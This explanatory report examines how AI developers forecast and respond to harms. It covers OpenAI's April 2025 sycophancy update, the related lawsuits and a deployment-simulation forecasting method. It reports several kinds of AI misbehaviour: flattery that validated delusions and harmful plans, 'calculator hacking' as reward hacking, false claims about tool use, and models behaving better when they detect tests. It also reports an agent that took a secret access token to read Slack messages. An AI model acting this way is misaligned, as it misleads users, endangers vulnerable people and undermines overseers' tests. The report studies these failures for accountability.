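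Both companies also edit cards after publishing them. Anthropic corrected Fable 5's card within two days. OpenAI changed Astra's card on three dates in September 2026. It first clarified which tests it had built after training, then corrected health scores and added two more models, and finally added a section on its personal agents, called dots. A warning in that section dates from 29 September, but the date at the top of the page is still 3 September. Both companies list their changes, but an auditor who wants to know what a card contained on the day of an incident needs a copy saved before that day.

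## A known risk that was not tested: ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users. The company withdrew the update within five days and published a step-by-step account of how the update had passed review. OpenAI's rules for the model already prohibited this behavior.

### What people already knew

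Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning that a model puts pleasing the user ahead of the truth or the user's welfare. Agreement alone doesn't count, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim or somebody's inflated view of their own work.

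The idea goes back to at least 2021, when the researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested that models trained on human approval might learn to seek approval instead of doing good work. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the problem in all five assistants they tested, including GPT-4. When they asked a factual question and then said they didn't think the answer was right, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to have written it. GPT-4 was the least likely of the five to adopt a user's wrong answer, which may have reassured OpenAI. But the researchers released their tests, so any developer could have run them on a later model.

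OpenAI had also put the risk in writing ten weeks before the update, in a section of its *Model Spec* (2025) headed "Don't be sycophantic". In one example, a user asks for a critique of a haiku that ignores the traditional syllable pattern, and an answer that only praises the poem breaks the rule.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave the most specific warning in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly if it supported them. After a few rounds of training, the model encouraged them. When only 2% of users rated it this way, the model learned to identify them from clues in their background and behaved normally with everyone else. The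 experiment showed that this training method could produce harmful behavior five months before OpenAI added ratings of this kind to ChatGPT's training. It couldn't show how often this would happen in a real product, because the simulated ratings were cruder than real ones.

### How the update passed its review

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company used at the time. The last was an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one.

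| Check | What it looked for | What it showed about this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Skill at maths, coding and chat; personality; general usefulness | Results generally looked good, but no test tracked sycophancy |
| Expert spot checks | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful in use | Some testers disliked the change in tone or felt that something was off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No problem that stopped the release |
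| Frontier-risk tests and red-teaming | Severe or unfamiliar harms, for the most advanced models and risky new products | No reported result |
| A/B test | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users liked the new version |

The safety tests mostly checked whether someone with bad intentions could get dangerous help from the model, but the people at risk from flattery were ordinary users with a bad idea or a false belief. OpenAI also tracked some kinds of model misbehaviour, such as deception, but used those results mostly to follow progress rather than to block a release. The update also had no system card, because OpenAI wrote those for big launches and expected this change to be fairly subtle.

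*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives more detail about the spot checks. Engineers had made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. Users responded better to the one known internally as HH, and those who used it were more likely to come back each day. But the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too prone to prolonging conversations and validating the user.

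OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the journalists that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. If the employees are right, some staff had identified sycophancy in this version, not just a vague oddity in its style.

OpenAI then had to choose between its testers' impressions and the trial results. It released the update because users in the trial had liked it, and has since called this the wrong decision. The results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because a trial that measures whether people like a model's answers can't show that flattery is the reason, and a more flattering model may well score higher.

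### Release and rollback

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained about absurd praise. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) repeats a more alarming report from a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

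Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. This was a quick way to reduce the flattery without retraining the model. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

That version had the problem too. It dated from late March, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because doing so would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The rollback removed the most obvious flattery, but hundreds of millions of people kept using a model that OpenAI considered too flattering.

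### Why the model became more flattering

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec. In the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

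An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If ratings make up a tenth of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, 7.7 to 6.3. If they make up four-tenths, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. The flattering answer comes out ahead whenever ratings make up more than a third of the total, even though the main signal still gives the honest answer more points.

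OpenAI called this an early assessment, and outsiders can't check it without the training data. The update also added newer information and changed how the model used memory, which is what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations. OpenAI thought that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model more flattering. Georgetown Law adds that Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, partly blamed the system message that the update launched with.

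Later research supports parts of this explanation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human judgements comparing pairs of answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and often when agreement was appropriate, which is evidence against the theory that people always reward flattery. But in the collection from real users of a chatbot-comparison site, the preference was much stronger when someone made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, with the more agreeable answer winning 23 percentage points more often than it lost. A thumbs-up in a private conversation could be even more biased, because the person giving it is the one receiving the praise.

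The same study suggests that memory deserves more suspicion as a cause of sycophancy than OpenAI gave it. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. When the Meta researchers put a description of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

### Scoring OpenAI's foresight

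OpenAI passes the weakest of the five tests of foresight because it had named the risk. It only partly passes the second. OpenAI warned in its rules that sycophancy "erodes trust" and showed what a flattering answer looked like, but the section on sycophancy did not mention people with delusions or suicidal thoughts. In GPT-4o's system card, OpenAI had listed emotional reliance as a subject for further study. It was researching the subject, but had not yet made this work part of its release process.

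OpenAI fails the third test by its own account, because before the update it had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy to use in release decisions. It therefore had little basis for estimating how common or severe the behaviour would be, so it fails the fourth as well. On the fifth, the main reward signal had been acting as a safeguard, but OpenAI weakened it without noticing and released the update despite its testers' doubts.

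A study that only matched predicted risk types to later harms would record this case as a success, because the company had named the harm before it happened. It would give the Model Spec entry the same credit as a warning backed by months of testing.

Some OpenAI staff had worried about a related danger for years. In 2020, Replika, an app for creating AI friends, ran on OpenAI's technology, and some users became very attached to the friends they created. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the underlying model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her evidence is about chatbots that people rely on emotionally, not the April update, but it identifies who could be harmed, which OpenAI's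 rule against sycophancy did not.

### Delusions, deaths and lawsuits

The harms linked to ChatGPT's flattery began before the update and continued after it. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders were receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Over the following months, ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died.

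These cases show that the problem was real, but not how common it was or how many of the crises would have happened anyway. Someone who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot more because of the illness. In a study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but heavy use could be a cause of loneliness, a result of it, or both. The finding still matters for the April decision because OpenAI had counted more frequent use in the update's favour.

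The best-known death is that of Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life on 11 April. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. He died about two weeks before the April update began rolling out, so an auditor should not count his death among its harms.

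Many more lawsuits followed. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Their lawyers say the cases arise from GPT-4o (Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 by December. The newest cases extend well beyond the April 2025 update. The boy in that article died in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default.

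Nine states have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more in October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. They present sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged, and they say that whistleblowers had made the dangers known inside the company.

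An auditor can sort these claims by who has accepted them:

- **OpenAI has admitted** that the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, that it had no release test for sycophancy, and that it overrode its testers' doubts.
- **Journalists have documented** people who had severe crises while using ChatGPT.
- **Plaintiffs allege** that ChatGPT caused particular deaths, that its design was defective, and that OpenAI encouraged dependence on purpose.

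The early court rulings don't settle the allegations. One suit concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. A federal judge allowed it to continue in April 2026, but the dispute was about whether it could run alongside a separate case in state court (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In the coordinated cases, a central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect it from the stricter law on defective products. A ruling on that question would not establish whether ChatGPT had caused anyone's death.

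### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI published its first estimates in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder calculated that, with about 800 million weekly users, this comes to roughly 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. Some people belong to more than one group.

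These figures estimate how many users seem to be in trouble, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. Many would have been unwell without ChatGPT, and some may have got useful help. The figures also date from after GPT-5's release, so they can't show what the April update did.

Rare conditions are also hard to count. If 0.02% of users really had signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's software wrongly flagged another 0.05%, it would report 0.07%, and five out of seven people in that total would have been counted by mistake. To miss fewer real cases, OpenAI accepts some false alarms, but it does not say how many. The software can also miss people, since some in crisis give no sign of it in what they type.

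### The tests OpenAI added

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with personality and other behaviour as possible reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. In September it began sending some conversations showing acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said followed safety rules more consistently (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)).

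The October update to GPT-5 scored much better than the August version on tests of difficult mental health conversations. The last column gives the verdict of clinicians who compared answers from the October version with GPT-4o's:

| Type of conversation | Acceptable answers, August | Acceptable answers, October | Fewer bad answers than GPT-4o, by clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 39% |
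| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

Software graded the August and October answers, and the share it marked as bad on psychosis and mania fell from 73% to 8%. The clinicians found a much smaller improvement, but they were comparing the new version with an older model on a different set of answers, and they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. The gap is a reason not to rely on the automated scores alone, particularly because OpenAI had trained the model towards the same definitions of a good answer that the software used to grade it.

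These scores are now more than a year old, and OpenAI has since moved to testing with longer, simulated conversations. Transluce's independent simulations also point to a real improvement since GPT-4o. The Meta study suggests that developers should include a user's profile and history in such tests, because a model that doesn't flatter users without this information may do so with it.

It is harder to test whether OpenAI would now hold back a popular but flattering update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The pressure that favoured HH was still there, though that does not show that OpenAI has broken its promise.

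### OpenAI's defence

In its review, OpenAI argued that it cannot predict every issue and that its tests will sometimes lag behind what it learns from real use. It also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that such use had not been a main focus of its safety work.

This is a fair defence of some misses. No team can write a test for a behaviour that nobody has thought of, and even a known behaviour can take forms that existing tests don't catch. The manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained often scored no worse than before on standard sycophancy tests. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), published a month before the update, argued that methods for reducing sycophancy work less well over several turns of conversation. A basic test might therefore have missed the worst conversations.

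But it is a poor defence of running no test at all. OpenAI had written a rule against sycophancy, other researchers had published ways to measure it, and the company was adding a training signal of a kind known to encourage it. OpenAI could have checked GPT-4o's answers for sycophancy before and after the change without predicting how people would use ChatGPT. The flattery was also blatant enough that OpenAI's own testers sensed it and users complained right away.

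Even real use doesn't reveal a problem unless someone is looking for it. The A/B test involved real use, and OpenAI took its results as a reason to release the update. In spring 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching ChatGPT conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. The company learned of the early delusions because some of the people who had them wrote to its chief executive.

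## Forecasting harms before release and checking the forecast

Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI had a rule against flattery but no estimate of how often the new model would break it. In June 2026 it published a method for making such estimates, called deployment simulation. OpenAI replays past ChatGPT conversations through an unreleased model, counts how often the model misbehaves, and repeats the count after release. This produces a numerical forecast that can turn out wrong for each kind of misbehaviour OpenAI tracks. System cards seldom contain such forecasts.

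### How the simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps. (Williams had also led the 2024 experiment with manipulative chatbots.)

1. OpenAI picks users' messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
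3. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI isn't yet tracking.
4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list, and an AI grader counts how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader counts the same behaviours in the new model's real conversations.

Suppose a user plans a trip with GPT-5.2 over six messages, then asks which museums are open on Mondays. OpenAI keeps the conversation through that question and has GPT-5.4 answer it. If GPT-5.4 falsely reports having looked up the opening hours, the grader records one case of lying about tools. If the grader finds 20 such cases in 100,000 replies, OpenAI forecasts the same rate after release.

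The main advantage is that users have already supplied the situations, so nobody has to invent them. Somebody still has to decide what counts as misbehaviour, and the third step only partly removes that need.

The researchers tried the method on the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, 11 of which concern what the model says, such as hateful content or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or evasive conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

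### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.4

Across all the releases, the typical forecast was fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The individual results for GPT-5.4 vary much more. These six include some of the best and the worst, in cases per 100,000 replies:

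| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Knowingly presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

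The method worked best in the first row, where lying about tools became three times as common and OpenAI's forecast was within 5% of the new rate. The error in the fifth row is more worrying after the events of 2025. OpenAI forecast that replies encouraging emotional reliance would become slightly rarer, but they became two and a half times as common.

### Comparison with simpler forecasts

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know at least whether a problem will get better or worse. OpenAI usually judges this using difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared this method with the simulation on nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts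 did so in 7.

The gap between the simulation and the difficult prompts is partly due to extremist content, which accounts for three of the prompts' six misses. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so they could not show a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the prompts 7 out of 10. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed by less than 1.5 times, the simulation was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time, but that figure covers only the 13 cases with larger changes, 12 of which it got right. Over all 27 cases, it was right 74% of the time.

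The simulation did not beat a stronger baseline, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66; researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before claiming an improvement). Its large errors in predicting invented facts and calculator hacking outweighed its success in predicting lies about tools.

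The researchers point out that the simulation was closer than the previous model's rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This supports the simulation less than it seems to, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on the categories that changed most, and nobody knows beforehand which those will be. The simulation was closer in only three of the other nine categories. A developer could reasonably use it to warn of large changes and rely on the previous model's rates for most of the rest.

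OpenAI's researchers preregistered the forecasts, meaning that they filed their predictions and scoring rules before seeing the outcome. They filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and filed new predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They then found and corrected two mistakes in their analysis, both of which had favoured the simulation.

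OpenAI made only the March forecasts entirely before release, and these did not clearly beat either the difficult prompts (p = 0.13) or the assumption of no change (p = 0.64). The final version narrowly beat the prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers say this should not count as confirmation because they made the last corrections after seeing the results. They published every stage, including the unflattering ones, which is what allows readers to judge the forecasts.

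### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 would use its web browser to do a calculation, then behave as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and treats it as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. The calculation may well be right, but a user who believes the model looked something up may trust the answer too much.

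For GPT-5.4, OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. The forecast was also wrong about the direction. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so OpenAI expected a large drop, but the rate more than tripled. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by a factor of only 3.2.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A faithful simulation should have produced the same rates as real use, because the model and the conversations were the same. In the categories with the worst errors, the rates differed, so the simulated ChatGPT must have differed from the real one in some way. Without those differences, the largest error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

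The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users, and they say they have since fixed this. This is encouraging because a software fault is easier to correct than a change in how people use a product. But they do not report a new ChatGPT forecast made with the corrected software.

Calculator hacking is also the only real evidence that the method can find misbehaviour nobody was tracking. It was the only significant new misbehaviour that OpenAI knew of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied, and the automated auditor found it when the researchers simulated GPT-5.1's release in retrospect. But the researchers already knew about it by then, and it was easy to find because in GPT-5.1 it was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study. This one success is weak evidence that the auditor would find something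 rarer or subtler.

The researchers also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 per 100,000 of GPT-5.4's replies. Their audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. At that rate, a new behaviour would have appeared about 20 times in the sample, so chance is unlikely to explain why the audit found nothing. The weaker point is their assumption that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times. If an auditor doesn't recognise a behaviour as a problem, it will miss the behaviour both before and after release, and the forecast will seem to have come true. OpenAI's separate search for conversations in which users became upset is a useful second check because it starts from the user's reaction.

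### Whether models can tell they are in a test

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, in which case its test results would understate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. Replaying real conversations as tests should reduce this problem, because they closely resemble ordinary use.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways. They gave GPT-5.2 transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also had monitors check the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for any discussion of how someone might grade or oversee it.

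| Source of the transcript | Copy classified it as a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming against developers | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29% |

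The copy correctly labelled 99–100% of the conventional tests in every group. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

The first column shows what a model can work out when asked, not what it notices unprompted during a task. On SWE-Bench, the copy identified every transcript as a test, but the model's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test. The other two columns come closer to measuring what the model notices unprompted, but they depend on it writing its thoughts down, which is becoming less dependable. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehaviour. The graders for lying and similar conduct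 also read this reasoning, so the forecasts could become less accurate too.

The replays triggered slightly less awareness than real conversations did. If the simulation only added artificial clues, the replays should have triggered more. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a commenter suggested that real conversations trigger awareness because tools sometimes fail or files change unexpectedly.

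### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times during one task, and each result affects what it does next. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model repeat the task on live systems, because it might delete files or leak data.

In each replay, a second model makes up what the tools would have returned. Williams and colleagues tested this on coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the new model. A judge model compared each replay with the original and tried to pick the real one. At first it picked the replay only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the second model the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool results, and read-only access to some live services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, about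 what guessing would produce.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI used the method again on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. It counted actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, and found 34 for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Although the total fell, some behaviours became more common, including searching for credentials.

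These replays were less convincing than the earlier ones. The judge picked Astra's replay as the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the original work, which had come from several models. Astra might therefore have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. This explanation is less likely because Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags after OpenAI removed every task in which either model had shown such awareness. However, Astra may have had suspicions it never wrote down. OpenAI also warns that the results reflect its own use of Astra more than its customers' use.

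### Failures too rare to sample

A random sample is a poor way of finding very rare events. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in every 10 million conversations, and a developer replays one million. The chance that a single conversation goes well is 0.9999999, and the chance that all million do is:

0.9999999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.905

The developer therefore has about a 9.5% chance of seeing the failure even once. The table repeats the calculation for other rates:

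| The failure occurs once in | Chance of at least one case in a million conversations | Conversations needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | 3 million |
| 10 million | 9.5% | 30 million |
| 100 million | 1% | 300 million |

If 800 million people each had one conversation a week with the model, such a failure would still happen about 80 times a week. OpenAI does not expect its method, as used in the study, to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it continues to use red-teaming and targeted tests for rare but severe harms.

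Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose the failure occurs only when people ask about mixing medicines, that these conversations make up 1% of the total, and that the failure occurs in one of every 100,000 of them. A developer who replayed a million of these conversations would expect to see the failure about ten times, and could divide the observed rate by 100 to get the overall rate. This works only if somebody can guess which conversations are risky, so the developer would again depend partly on its staff's imagination.

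### Side effects found after drug approval

Drug regulators have the same problem with rare events. If a company tests a drug on 3,000 people, and one person in 10,000 has a dangerous reaction, the trial has only about a 26% chance of including even one case.

Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010 to see how often new risks emerged after approval. According to their abstract, reproduced by katheride in *Hot Topics*, a medical library's blog, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one significant safety event after approval. The 123 events included 61 new boxed warnings, 59 FDA safety communications, and 3 withdrawals from the market. For the affected drugs, the first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

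So a third of new drugs had a significant safety problem that emerged only later, despite clinical trials and a regulator that can refuse approval. It would be unreasonable to expect AI developers to foresee everything. The FDA's haste may also have contributed. Safety events were about twice as frequent for drugs it approved through its accelerated route or close to a deadline, although those drugs may have been riskier for other reasons.

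A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), covers 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. It found later safety actions for 69% of them, the first after a median of 2.2 years. The study also counted ordinary new warnings, which Downing and colleagues had left out, so its results don't show that drug approval has become less safe.

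Mooghali and colleagues also found that safety actions followed for 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for more analysis of the drugs that worried it most, or people may find more problems when they look for them. If the second explanation is right, an AI developer that measures carefully after release could appear to have worse foresight than one that doesn't look.

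The comparison with drugs is limited because AI models change much faster. A drug's formula normally stays the same for years, whereas OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 in seven months. Common failures of a chatbot can show up within days because so many people use it, but if a harm took four years to appear, people would have used many models by then, and it would be hard to tell which had caused it. Developers do have one advantage over drug companies because they can replay a million conversations without exposing anyone to the replies.

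### What replay can miss

Old conversations are a good guide only if people will use the new model in much the same way. People mostly used GPT-5.4 as they had used GPT-5.2, and the change in conversations caused less error than the flaws in the simulation. A major new feature could change how people use a model more. For example, conversations from before a model could edit files would contain few requests that might lead it to delete a company's database. Even without new features, rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, so the researchers now think it may be better to use only the most recent conversations.

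The sample includes long conversations, but the new model writes only the last reply in each, as in OpenAI's early mental health tests. The simulation therefore can't show whether GPT-5.4 would itself have led a user into a delusion over several weeks. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, which may be true on average but not for harms that build up slowly. Simulating only the last reply could explain the large forecast error on emotional reliance, though the study doesn't show that it did.

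Replay might have stopped the April 2025 update that made the model flatter users, since users noticed the flattery in ordinary conversations within days. But somebody would have had to count flattery as misbehaviour, and it is still not one of the 20 categories. The closest categories are encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs.

The method is weakest on harm to people outside the conversation. The grader checks whether a reply breaks a rule, but it has no record of what the user does next. If a fraudster asks for an affectionate letter to a lonely widow, the reply may look innocent. Even a perfect forecast of how often the model will write such letters would not show how many people will lose money.

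The sample also leaves out many conversations in which such harm might begin. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, and other companies' products built on its models. Someone planning a crime has a reason to use a temporary chat or refuse permission, so the true rates of misuse could be higher than those measured.

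### Forecasts by outsiders

Private conversations are the best material for this method, but only the developer has them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who agreed to publication in return for free access to older versions of ChatGPT.

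Replaying about 100,000 WildChat conversations gave rougher but still useful estimates. Williams and colleagues found that estimates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations. In about 64% of comparisons between two models, WildChat correctly showed which would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared at a similar rate in the WildChat replays and in real use, although people had written the WildChat messages long before that model existed.

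Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on dishonest and similar conduct from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The age and simplicity of the conversations seem to matter more. About two-thirds of those in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for the six categories closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for the rest.

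Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll are not sure why. Ordinary chats may reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as false answers. The judge was an OpenAI model and might have favoured the company's other models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

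An outside auditor who uses WildChat today can't check the estimates against the real rates, because those come from private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll could check theirs because they had OpenAI's data, and they urge other companies to make the same comparison for their own models. Unless a company grants early access, outsiders also can't run a model until it is released, when users are already encountering the failures that a forecast was meant to predict.

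## Whether publicity or severity decides what gets fixed

Critics often suspect that companies fix whatever is in the news first. We can test this by checking whether, of two equally severe harms, developers fix the more publicized one sooner. The comparison has to hold severity equal because journalists tend to cover the worst harms, so a company that ranked harms purely by severity could also appear to be following the news.

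No published study appears to have measured severity, publicity and time to a fix for the same set of AI harms. The available evidence is one study of companies' public responses, a record of changes to securities filings, and a few well-documented cases. It suggests that publicity helps companies discover harms, but there is much less evidence that publicity changes the order in which they fix known harms.

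### Measuring severity, publicity and time to a fix

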